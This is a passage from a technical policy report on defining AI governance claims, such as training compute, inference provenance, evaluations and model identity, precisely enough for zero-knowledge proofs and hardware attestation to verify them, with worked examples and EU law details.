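# Common definitions for cryptographic proofs of AI governance claims

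## What a proof of a governance claim does and does not establish

A governance claim is a statement about an AI model or its developer that a law, agreement or voluntary commitment depends on. Many such claims concern training compute, the total computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a United States executive order used 10^26 FLOP until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement in both cases has relied on developers' own reports.

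Developers have commercial reasons not to open their weights, training data and logs to an inspector. A zero-knowledge proof may offer a way around this, because it proves cryptographically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about the secret data behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model in advance and then prove that each response came from that model. The paper lists checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development as one possible use.

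A proof of this kind establishes that a single mathematical condition holds, but not that the condition means the same as the claim a developer attaches to it, such as "trained below the limit" or "passed the safety evaluation".

### A list of numbers below a limit

Suppose a developer keeps a list of how much computation each training job used, in some agreed unit. The developer wants to convince a regulator, without showing the list, that the numbers on it add up to less than 100.

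The developer begins by publishing a commitment, a short value C computed from the list and a random number r. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the two properties that make a commitment useful. It is hiding, which means that C reveals nothing about the list, and it is binding, which means that the developer cannot later open C to a different list. The statement to prove then takes the form of a relation, the exact condition that links public inputs to secret data:

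C = Com(a₁, …, aₙ; r) and a₁ + … + aₙ < 100

Here C and the limit of 100 are the public inputs. The list and the random number are the witness, the secret data that make the relation true.

A proof system works with additions and multiplications in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime, so a programmer has to rewrite the relation as arithmetic constraints in that field. The result is called a circuit, a term that here also covers a program run in a provable virtual machine. A setup step turns the circuit into a short public value called the verification key. The verifier, who may be the regulator or anyone else, runs a program that checks the proof against the key and the public inputs and returns "accept" or "reject". In proof systems without such a key, the verifier uses a description or digest of the circuit instead. In both cases, the proof applies only to that one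 circuit.

The proof gives three guarantees: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). In practical systems, soundness holds against provers with limited computing power. Balan and colleagues also distinguish a proof that a witness exists from a proof that the prover knows one. The difference matters even for the small list. If a commitment hides perfectly, every list, including a list of zeros, fits C for some choice of r. A suitable list therefore always exists, so a proof of its existence would be worthless, and the developer has to prove knowledge of a list that fits.

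### Hardware attestation, the other route

A chip can replace the mathematics. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that runs a program and signs a statement that this program ran on this data. For the list above, the chip would run the adding program and sign the result together with a hash, or short fingerprint, of the program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes the same technique for showing that a developer trained, evaluated and deployed the same model. The chip would hash the weights and code at each stage, and the verifier would compare the hashes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that attach a verifiable receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation it took, so that an auditor can add up the amounts.

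Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, and parts of it already work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated how several parties could inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one organisation. Attestation requires trust in the chip's maker and in the chip's resistance to tampering. Harack considers confidential computing, the industry's name for this family of techniques, probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a serious effort by the United States or China to break it.

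A signed hash also establishes little until somebody has read the program it identifies. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for agencies that award public grants, has auditors check attestations against a reference manifest. An agency that both runs the system and maintains the manifest has a conflict of interest, so the paper describes an independent custodian as preferable. Most verifiers will never read the circuit behind a verification key, so they too depend on somebody else having read it.

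*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) groups both routes under "trusted computers" and describes what they certify as Output = Program(Input). Its example is a self-driving car whose owner wants it to stop at stop signs. A certificate can show that a given program ran on the camera feed and produced the output, but not that the program recognises stop signs.

### Two developers, one label

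In a variation on the earlier list, each training job also has a category. Two developers each publish a proof labeled "training compute below 100".

| Category | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 55 | 70 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 20 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 25 | 45 |
| Sum of all entries | 90 | 135 |
| Sum that the circuit computes | 90 | 90 |

Developer B's circuit adds up only the computation used for pre-training and fine-tuning. Both proofs are sound, both developers committed to accurate lists, and the verifier accepts both proofs. Yet Developer B used 50% more computation than Developer A, and would exceed the limit under Developer A's relation.

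The regulator sees two commitments, the number 100, and two acceptances. The verification keys differ, but that is weak evidence of a discrepancy, because two programmers who implement the same relation differently will also get different keys. To find the discrepancy, someone has to compare the two circuits, or the documents they were written from, and notice the missing category. Whether synthetic data should count then depends on the meaning of "training compute", which cryptography cannot settle.

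### What "proof of training" can mean

These two developers are invented, but the research literature contains a real case in which one label covers two relations.

In the older sense, a proof of training shows that somebody carried out a training computation correctly. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write out the relation for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds a model from many decision trees. The public inputs are a commitment C_M to the model M and a commitment C_D to the dataset D. The relation holds when

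C_M = Com(M; r), C_D = Com(D; ρ) and M = Train(D)

where r and ρ are random numbers and Train is the public training algorithm. The circuit does not have to repeat the training. It takes the finished trees, works out which leaf each data point reaches, rebuilds the statistics at every node from the leaves upwards, and checks that each split was the best available. Melissaris and colleagues prove that this check accepts a model if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it. For language models, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) builds the relation from individual update steps. An accepted proof implies that the developer did not slip in a forbidden sample, skip or reorder updates, or change the training settings, within the tolerances that rounding introduces.

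Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use the same term for a different relation:

v = L(f(S))

Here f is the model with the committed weights, S is a set of text sequences, L is a scoring function such as the model's prediction error, and v is the claimed score. The auditor fixes L and an acceptable range of scores before the developer commits to the weights, and chooses S only afterward, so that the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The relation does not include the training data or the update steps. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, contrasting their relation with an earlier one by Garg and colleagues, M = Train(D), and they caution against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

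The names "process proof" and "outcome proof" keep the two apart. A regulator can draw quite different conclusions from them.

| Question | Process proof | Outcome proof |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared algorithm produce this model from the committed data? | Yes | No answer |
| How many update steps did the run take? | An answer, if the relation fixes or counts the steps | No answer |
| Does the model reach a given score? | No answer | Yes, on the auditor's sequences |
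| Did the developer carry out other runs beforehand? | No answer | No answer |

An outcome proof cannot show that training stayed within a compute limit, because its relation leaves out the training steps. A model trained with ten times the permitted compute would pass as easily as any other, and would probably score higher. Liang and colleagues count this omission as an advantage, because it keeps the computation needed for their proof from growing with the number of training steps. A process proof does not establish whether the model has a certain skill or weakness, since a faithfully executed training run can produce a model of any quality. It also covers only the run in its relation, so a proof of fine-tuning leaves out the far larger computation that produced the base model.

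Writers on governance use the term even more broadly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) groups proof of training with proof-of-learning, which uses the randomness of training to certify how a model was produced, and with protocols in which inspectors analyse logs from a sample of chips. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that proof-of-learning gives a statistical guarantee, not a cryptographic one.

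Similarly, proofs of inference, which show that a given model produced a given output, give slightly different meanings to "this output came from model X". *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares a new system of that name with FlashProve. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the point at which it stops and any random choice among likely words. A FlashProve proof by default covers one token (a word or part of a word), the most probable one given the preceding text, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a complete but shorter reply. A Sable proof, however, applies to an integer version of the model, which Solberg built to make exact proofs possible. On one test text, this version's first choice of token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions.

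### What developers can prove in late 2026

In mid-2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) described the computing overhead of zero-knowledge proofs as enormous and confidential computing as more promising. For inference, that judgement is already out of date. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove complete replies in zero knowledge, though for much smaller models. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing way to check outsourced inference, cites timings for FlashProve on Llama 4, a model with about 400 billion parameters.

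The table lists these figures alongside those for training. The systems ran on different hardware and at different security levels, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| What the proof covers | Model size | Reported proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One next token after a 1,024-token prompt, weights hidden (FlashProve) | 400.7 billion parameters, of which a token uses 16.15 billion | 58.8 seconds | *Maverick* |
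| A sequence of 4,096 tokens, without zero knowledge (Sable) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| A whole reply, in zero knowledge (DeepProve) | 124 and 270 million | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | Gailly and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to the model (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One step of full training, image classifier (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
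| Score on 512 tokens that the auditor chose (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | 131 seconds, main operations only | Liang and colleagues |

Process proofs are far less developed. According to figures collected by Xia and colleagues, proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At 250 seconds per step, proving a run of 1,000 steps would occupy a graphics processor for almost three days. Proofs of full training have been limited to networks of around ten million parameters. Nobody has proved the pre-training of a frontier model, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have proposed a design for doing so.

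The outcome figure also needs care, because Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on synthetic inputs and added up the results. At their measured rates, a developer would first need about half an hour to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model. Even so, an outcome proof takes far less computation than any other "proof of training" that a developer of a large model could offer, so a regulator who asks for a proof of training without specifying the kind should expect to receive an outcome proof.

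### False proofs, wrong relations and incomplete records

A verifier can accept a proof and still reach a wrong conclusion. The causes fall into three groups with different remedies.

A proof is false if the verifier accepts it although the stated relation does not hold. The known cases in proofs about AI come largely from the arithmetic. Suppose the circuit for the list of numbers works modulo 101, and the developer's list contains 60 and 50. The true sum is 110, but the circuit computes 9, which is below 100, so the verifier accepts. Real systems use far larger primes, but models also produce far larger sums. Sable's prime is close to 2^31, and a single sum inside a language model can reach 2^30, so Solberg has to add bounds to every constraint to rule out such wrapping. Melissaris and colleagues found that earlier proofs of training and inference had gaps of this type, which let a dishonest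 provider force an overflow and pass off a model that the declared training never produced. Melissaris and colleagues closed the gap with range checks on the intermediate values. Testing and formal verification are the remedies, and both are advancing. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol secure in the proof-checking language Lean, but they only tested the programs that implement it. The corresponding failure in hardware is a chip that signs a false statement because someone has tampered with it or stolen its key.

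Developer B's proof belongs to the next group, true proofs of the wrong relation. A cryptographer who audited it would find no errors, because the circuit does exactly what its programmer intended. The same failure occurs on a larger scale when a regulator who needs to know about training compute is given an outcome proof. The remedy is a published definition precise enough that two programmers working from it independently would write circuits that accept and reject the same cases. Attestation needs such a definition just as much, since a chip will sign the output of whichever program the developer loads.

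Incomplete records are harder to deal with. Developer B could adopt Developer A's three-category circuit but leave the synthetic-data jobs off the list before committing to it. The relation would then be correct and the proved statement true, but only of a list that omits a third of the computation. Binding prevents the developer from changing the list after committing to it, but does not reveal jobs omitted beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer who produces all the commitments can also fabricate a consistent set for computations that never took place. They propose that an auditor install devices on the network between the machines to record the traffic independently. Some designs exclude the problem by assumption. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies a property of a model relative to a committed dataset, and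 its threat model excludes providers who can freely choose or forge that dataset.

Some claims depend on facts that no stored record can settle, such as an expert's judgement or a physical measurement. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that such claims cannot in general have zero-knowledge proofs. In one of their examples, a company wants to show that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test. A partner who cannot run the test has no protection against invented results, but running it requires learning the molecule's structure. If the laboratory signs each result, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds validly signed results that support its claim, without revealing the molecule to the partner.

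When a proof relies on signed data, the verifier must trust the signer, who sees the secret data, to sign only genuine answers. The same is true of a compute total calculated from signed meter readings. A regulator who receives such a total needs to know who holds the signing keys and whether any of the developer's chips ran without a meter.

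## Deciding which claims need a common definition first

A published definition prevents provers from giving a valid proof of the wrong relation, but parties need time to negotiate one, and some claims hardly need it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the precise specification of rules a critical open challenge and leaves it to other work. Four questions help to decide which claims to define first.

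### The test

1. Could two honest developers with identical facts reach different answers?
2. By how much could their answers differ?
3. Would the difference change the verdict at the threshold?
4. Will anyone compare the results across developers or countries?

The test deliberately assumes that both developers are honest. A common definition can only remove the difference that remains when they have the same accurate records but read the claim differently, and such a difference exists whenever a competent engineer could defend two readings. If their answers differ because one developer hid a log, the remedy is better evidence, and if two power meters disagree, it is a better meter.

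For a quantity, the ratio s of the largest defensible answer to the smallest is a convenient measure of the difference. Developer B in the earlier example could report 135 or 90, so s = 1.5. Yes-or-no claims have no such ratio, because the two answers contradict each other.

If T is the threshold and x the smallest defensible total, the choice of reading decides the verdict whenever

x < T ≤ s · x

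With s = 1.5 and T = 10^25 FLOP, this affects every developer whose smallest total lies between about 6.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Totals far from the threshold are unaffected. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. A reading would have to exclude almost three-quarters of that computation to bring the model below 10^25 FLOP, or multiply it by more than 2.6 to bring it above 10^26. Present totals are an incomplete guide, though, because a threshold gives developers a reason to plan runs that end just below it and to favour whichever reading puts them there.

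A claim can need a common definition even where no threshold exists, if people compare developers' results. For example, a ranking would wrongly show Developers A and B as equal. If nobody compares the results and no result is close to a threshold, each developer can publish its own definition next to its proof.

If honest developers cannot differ on a claim, the parties need only a technical format. If developers can differ, and a verdict or comparison depends on the difference, the parties need a common definition before anyone writes a circuit.

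### Eleven claims and what each one needs

The claims below come from laws with compute thresholds, from commitments developers could make and from verification proposals. For example, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list total FLOP, GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run) and the absence of reinforcement learning among the claims a developer could commit to before training.

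The parties have to agree on different things for different claims. They may need a technical format, which specifies encodings and numerical settings, or an inclusion rule, which specifies which activities count towards a total. Other claims need a procedure, which specifies who does what, in which order and under which conditions, or a classifier, which is any public rule, whether a program or a written list, that assigns items to categories. Some claims are judgements, and agreeing on any of these is not enough for them.

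| Claim | How far honest answers can differ | When the difference matters | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This file matches that commitment | Not at all, once the encoding is fixed | Never | Technical format |
| This output came from that model | By occasional tokens | When the verifier requires an exact match | Technical format |
| Total training compute | By a factor of 1.5 in the earlier example | Near a threshold and in any ranking | Inclusion rule |
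| GPU-hours | By the idle and failed hours | Near a limit and in any ranking | Inclusion rule |
| A named evaluation was completed | Yes against no | When the tested version is not the released one | Agreed procedure |
| A score was reached | 30% against 83% in the example below | When the pass mark lies in between | Agreed procedure |
| No undeclared run exists | Yes against no | When a run is small or spread over several sites | Agreed procedure |
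| Share of compute spent on safety | 6% against 17% in the example below | When a pledge lies in between, and in any ranking | Agreed classifier, plus an inclusion rule |
| Training data excluded a category | Yes against no | When the data contain borderline material | Agreed classifier |
| No reinforcement learning took place | Yes against no | When the developer used a borderline method | Agreed classifier |
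| Risk is acceptably low | Yes against no | Whenever assessors disagree | Judgement that no circuit can settle |

### Claims that need only a technical format

Two developers who commit to the same bytes with the same random number get the same value if they also agree on the hash function, the number format and the order of the parts. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a developer hashes together the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights, and anyone who joins these in another order gets a different result. Such a mistake causes a false alarm rather than a false match. Developers can catch it by hashing a single test file with a known hash, and none of them gains from one order over another.

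The origin of an output is a harder case, because rounding can change a model's answers. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the outputs of two widely used programs for running language models vary with the software and hardware setup, but that a checker who knows the setup can recompute them bit for bit. The checker does not need the same chip, since Cankaya reproduced the results of several Nvidia processors in software. The parties therefore have to agree on which details of the setup the provider records. They must also agree on which numerical version of the model counts and whether the proof covers a complete reply, the two points on which Sable and FlashProve differ. An engineer can write out these options in full, so the claim belongs here, provided that the parties have already settled what "that model" refers to.

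Some claims about training are equally tractable. Xia and colleagues describe proofs of differentially private training, a method that limits how much any single example can influence the model. The circuit checks at each step that the developer clipped every example's contribution and added the declared amount of noise. Researchers have already defined this method exactly, so the parties only need to choose the clipping limit and the noise level.

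### Claims that need an inclusion rule

Adding up training compute is easy to express in a circuit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a running counter:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ the declared maximum

F_step(t) is the computation that the private training specification implies for step t, and the counter starts at the first step of the developer's declared run. The formula doesn't specify whether to count an abandoned earlier run, the computation used to generate synthetic data, or the training of a larger model whose answers the new model learned to imitate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists such imitation, called distillation, as a way around a compute threshold, along with fine-tuning and training that crosses reporting boundaries. Developers can exploit all of these by arguing about what to include, so the rule for each activity has to be set before anyone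 writes the circuit.

GPU-hours also need a common definition, because developers can count them differently. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, and a cluster of that size accumulates about 393,000 GPU-hours for each day it is reserved. One developer may include days when engineers were repairing the cluster, while another counts only the hours when the chips were training. Newer chips also do more computation per hour than older ones, so comparing GPU-hours requires a list of chip types and conversion factors.

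A well-defined total can still be the wrong thing to prove, and the test will not reveal this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may take only 10^24 in another, if the second design lets the model make repeated attempts or reason for longer during use. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that aggregate figures such as total training FLOP would not be enough to detect covert AI development. The parties should use policy analysis to ask whether a compute limit serves its purpose before they put work into an inclusion rule.

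### Claims that need an agreed procedure

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how two people can disagree about whether an evaluation took place. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The claim "The institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards" is therefore true of the version it examined but not of the released product. A circuit can check a signed test record against a committed model, but only a procedure can require that the tested version be the released one. The procedure must also specify the tasks, the testers' access and the conditions for calling the test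 complete.

A numerical score can be ambiguous if the claim doesn't specify how it was measured. The relation in the outcome proof by Liang and colleagues leaves honest developers no room to differ, so a claim in that form would need only a technical format. Benchmark claims in ordinary use specify much less. Suppose a model solves each task with probability 0.3 and its attempts are independent. Its expected score is 30% with one attempt per task, but 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, if the developer allows five attempts and counts any success. With a pass mark of 50%, the model would be expected to fail under the first procedure and pass under the second. Prompts, tools and time limits can have similar effects, so the parties have to agree on a procedure.

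"No undeclared run exists" differs from the other claims in this class because the developer's records cannot contain the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task into accounting for all use of known data centres and checking that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. The network monitors that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose help with part of the accounting, because an auditor can detect extra steps by comparing the number of recorded exchanges with the declared number of steps. They cannot detect activity on clusters where nobody has installed them. For hidden sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to train large models across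 several sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

A party can therefore establish at most that an agreed search found no gap. The search also needs a minimum size for the activities it covers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its scope to activities that use thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. That wording is adequate for a research report, but it fits both 2,000 chips for two months and 9,000 chips for six months, and the second involves 13.5 times as many GPU-hours. A treaty with the same wording would leave room for an honest dispute over which runs a state had to declare.

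### Claims that need an agreed classifier

Suppose a developer promises to use a tenth of its compute for safety. It uses 600 units of compute for research and training, 250 to serve its own customers and 150 through cloud companies that sell access to its models. Work that everyone would call safety research takes 60 of the 600 units. That is 10% of the compute for research and training, or 6% of the total. If the developer also counts 40 units used to train the model to refuse harmful requests, the 10% rises to about 17%.

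Disagreement over the total already arises in practice. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it is debatable whether cloud partners' capacity belongs to the developer, which earns revenue from it but may be unable to move it to research. Anthropic books all the revenue from sales through cloud partners and pays for the capacity. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the capacity. Epoch AI follows each company's own treatment, which is reasonable for an estimate but would make a comparison of safety shares misleading. A rule about which capacity to include can settle the total. Sorting research jobs into "safety" and "other" is harder, because log files won't contain those labels until people agree how to assign them.

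Claims about excluded data also depend on how documents are sorted. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues replace "the data contained no such material" with a claim that a circuit can check: that a public classifier flags less than a certain fraction of the dataset. Two honest developers who use different classifiers can reach opposite verdicts on the same documents. The design also checks only a sample of the data, which can support the claim that the flagged share is small but cannot show that it is zero, as the word "excluded" implies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly distinguishes a rule on 90% of a model's training data, which it considers within reach of its methods, from a rule on 100%, which a developer could break with very little computation.

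The claim "No reinforcement learning took place" needs a common definition because engineers who know which training program they ran may still disagree about whether it counts as reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list direct preference optimisation as a reinforcement-learning method. It trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model, and many engineers would call it an alternative to reinforcement learning. Two developers who both used it could truthfully make opposite claims. The parties need a list that assigns each training method to a category, and a rule for methods not yet invented. They also need to state which training stages the claim covers, because developers mostly use these methods after pre-training.

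### Judgements that no circuit can settle

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a hypothetical rule against developing a model further while it would pose "unmanageable security risks". Two boards could study the same test results and disagree about whether the risks are unmanageable, because they accept different odds of a disaster or value the benefits differently. A programmer who put a numerical limit into a circuit would be adopting one board's view, and the other board would have no reason to accept the proof. Ansari cites a related criticism from Carey, who argues that the EU AI Act leaves private actors to define the risk by relying on the term "systemic risk".

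A circuit can show who made the judgement and on what evidence. For example, a developer could prove that four of five named assessors signed an approval of the committed model after they had received the committed test results. The parties can also replace the judgement with a procedure. The sample rules in Cankaya's system overview would permit only approved AI systems, which might qualify by passing a standardised set of evaluations. The people who choose the evaluations and the pass mark would then be making the judgement. In either case the label should match the relation, so it could be "approved by the panel" or "passed version 3 of the test set" but not "low risk".

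### When two parties can agree their own definition

Two governments, or a regulator and a developer, can often write their own definition into their agreement instead of using a common one. A private definition is sufficient if both parties can inspect the circuit, only they rely on the result, and they have a way to resolve disputes and make changes. Cankaya's system overview describes such an arrangement for rival states such as the United States and China. The inspecting side receives only disclosures in a format that both sides have agreed on in advance. When a check fails, the two sides follow a joint procedure with increasing disclosure until they can attribute the failure to a technical fault or to cheating. Two parties can also move faster than a large committee, which matters if they need an agreement within months.

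The arrangement fails when somebody else has to use the result. Suppose countries X and Y set a limit of 100 on pre-training and fine-tuning, while Y and Z set the same limit but also count synthetic data. A training run by Developer B, in country Y, totals 90 under the first agreement and 135 under the second. It complies with only the first, so Z cannot use a proof that satisfies X. Ten countries that negotiate in pairs could end up with 45 definitions, each with its own circuit to audit.

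This problem remains even when countries share institutions. Ansari treats bilateral and multilateral agreements as one case because both let countries set up joint certification bodies and recognise each other's certificates. But a foreign certificate is useful to a country only if it certifies the same relation the country uses, or one the country can convert into its own.

Two parties may also share an interest in a weak definition. If developers in both countries depend heavily on synthetic data, both governments may prefer to leave it out of the definition, and everyone else would see a reassuring figure that omits much of the computation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* suggests a regulator, an international standards body or a consortium of several interests as the independent custodian of the list of approved programs behind an attestation,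 although it leaves open how these would coordinate. A definition needs such a custodian at least as much, because anyone who can alter the relation can change the result without changing any program that a developer runs.

A bilateral agreement can avoid most of these difficulties by adopting a common definition and setting its own limit and level of checking. Under the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an auditor examines a random sample of training steps. If 1% of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.004% chance of missing them all. If a developer falsifies one step in a run of 100,000, the same sample has only a 1% chance of finding it. A domestic regulator may accept those odds and two rival states may require a larger sample, but both would be checking the same total.

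## Fixing what the claim is about: the model, the training run and the developer

Two parties that compute the same total in the same way can still disagree about which model, training run and company it belongs to. A commitment to weights identifies one exact file, but legislators write about longer-lasting subjects, such as a model that customers use under one name through many updates or a company made up of dozens of legal entities. The parties therefore have to define the subject of a claim before they work on the property to be proved.

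### The same weights in a true claim and a false one

Suppose a developer produces four sets of weights over a year, with compute counted in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Weights | Trained from | Compute added | Total back to the random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Random numbers | 80 | 80 |
| Chat, March | Base | 10 | 90 |
| Chat, September | Chat, March | 20 | 110 |
| Coding | Base | 15 | 95 |

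California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 100 units. That total includes later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

In March the developer commits to the first chat weights and proves that their total is below 100. The claim "this checkpoint was trained with less than 10^26 operations" will always be true, because the file and its history cannot change. In September the developer replaces the weights behind the same product name. The claim "this model was trained with less than 10^26 operations" is now false, although the March proof still verifies. A verifier who sees only the label "model" and an old commitment cannot tell that the weights have changed. A claim about a model therefore needs a date, and the developer has to renew the proof after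 each update.

The following terms keep the possible subjects apart.

| Term | Meaning | How a proof identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One exact set of weights | One commitment |
| Variant | The checkpoints a developer offers, one after another, under one name | A dated list of commitments |
| Model | All checkpoints that one developer derives from the same large pre-training run | A register of commitments, each linked to its parent |
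| System | One or more models and the software around them | Commitments to every component and to the settings |

In the example, the two chat checkpoints form one variant and all four checkpoints belong to one model. The model's total could mean the highest figure on any one line of descent, which is 110, or the sum of all the work, which is 125. With a limit of 120, the model would be under the limit by the first definition and over it by the second. The coding work did not contribute to the chat variant, so the first definition is the better choice where the limit is used as a proxy for capability.

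### Where a model begins and ends in European law

The definition of "model" in the table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Everything the provider, or someone acting for the provider, later does to the model is part of the same lifecycle, before and after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil, compress and merge models in ways that leave no clear boundary between one model and the next.

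The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

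Under an earlier draft, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a provider's own modification would have created a distinct new model if it used more than a third of the original compute, and a new version of the old model otherwise. A developer who added reinforcement learning that used half as much compute as pre-training would have had two models under the draft, but has only one under the final text. The final rule works better for compute claims, because a developer cannot restart the compute count by declaring an update to be a new model. It works less well for evaluation claims, because the tested and released versions count as one model even if they differ, as GPT-5.5's did.

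To make this kind of model usable in a proof, a developer can include the parent's commitment in each new one:

C_new = Com(new weights, C_parent; r)

The verifier can then trace any checkpoint back to the base, but the link records only what the developer declared. Showing that the new weights came from the parent requires a process proof of the training between them.

### When somebody else modifies the model

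The European Commission applies a different rule to a downstream modifier, meaning a company that changes a model without acting for the original provider. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is the one-third test:

3M > O

M is the training compute used for the modification and O is the training compute of the original model. The test is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A company whose modification meets the test takes on a provider's duties, but its documentation duties cover only the modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to carry it too.

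If the modifier doesn't know O and cannot estimate it, the test instead uses a fixed value of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other. For an original trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit for M is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP using the true O, but 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP using the fixed value. So two companies that each make the same modification with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would get opposite results if only one of them knew O. A proof of the test should therefore publicly show which value of O it uses and where that value came from.

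A chain of modifiers creates another gap. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the total grows by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2. Yet none of them passes the test if each treats the model it received as the original. Measuring M from the last checkpoint for which someone accepted a provider's duties would close this gap.

A modification can also matter when it uses well below a third of the original compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a small model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. It also estimates that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went into post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. That is a quarter of the remaining 80%, so a company that did the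 same post-training on another developer's base model would have stayed below the one-third threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

The alternative is to compare behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. An outcome proof could express the second comparison as the share of n test questions on which the committed models disagree:

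D = (number of questions with different answers) / n

The parties would then call the modified model new if D exceeded an agreed limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues see no objective way to set that limit and leave it to policymakers. Unlike a commitment, a behavioural test should not flag a model as new merely because an engineer stored its weights in another format. But it can miss a rare and dangerous change that the test questions do not cover. For most claims, the compute test is a reasonable trigger, with a behavioural test as a second trigger for modifications below the compute threshold.

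### Variants and systems

A large developer may derive many variants from one base model, and proving every claim for each variant would be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes in its issue brief *Measuring Training Compute* that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

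"Best" needs a definition before a circuit can use it. The Forum would accept public or private benchmarks, the developer's holistic evaluation or other criteria. A circuit can handle only a published score s, and the claim that v* is the best variant then requires

s(v*) ≥ s(v) for every variant v on the register

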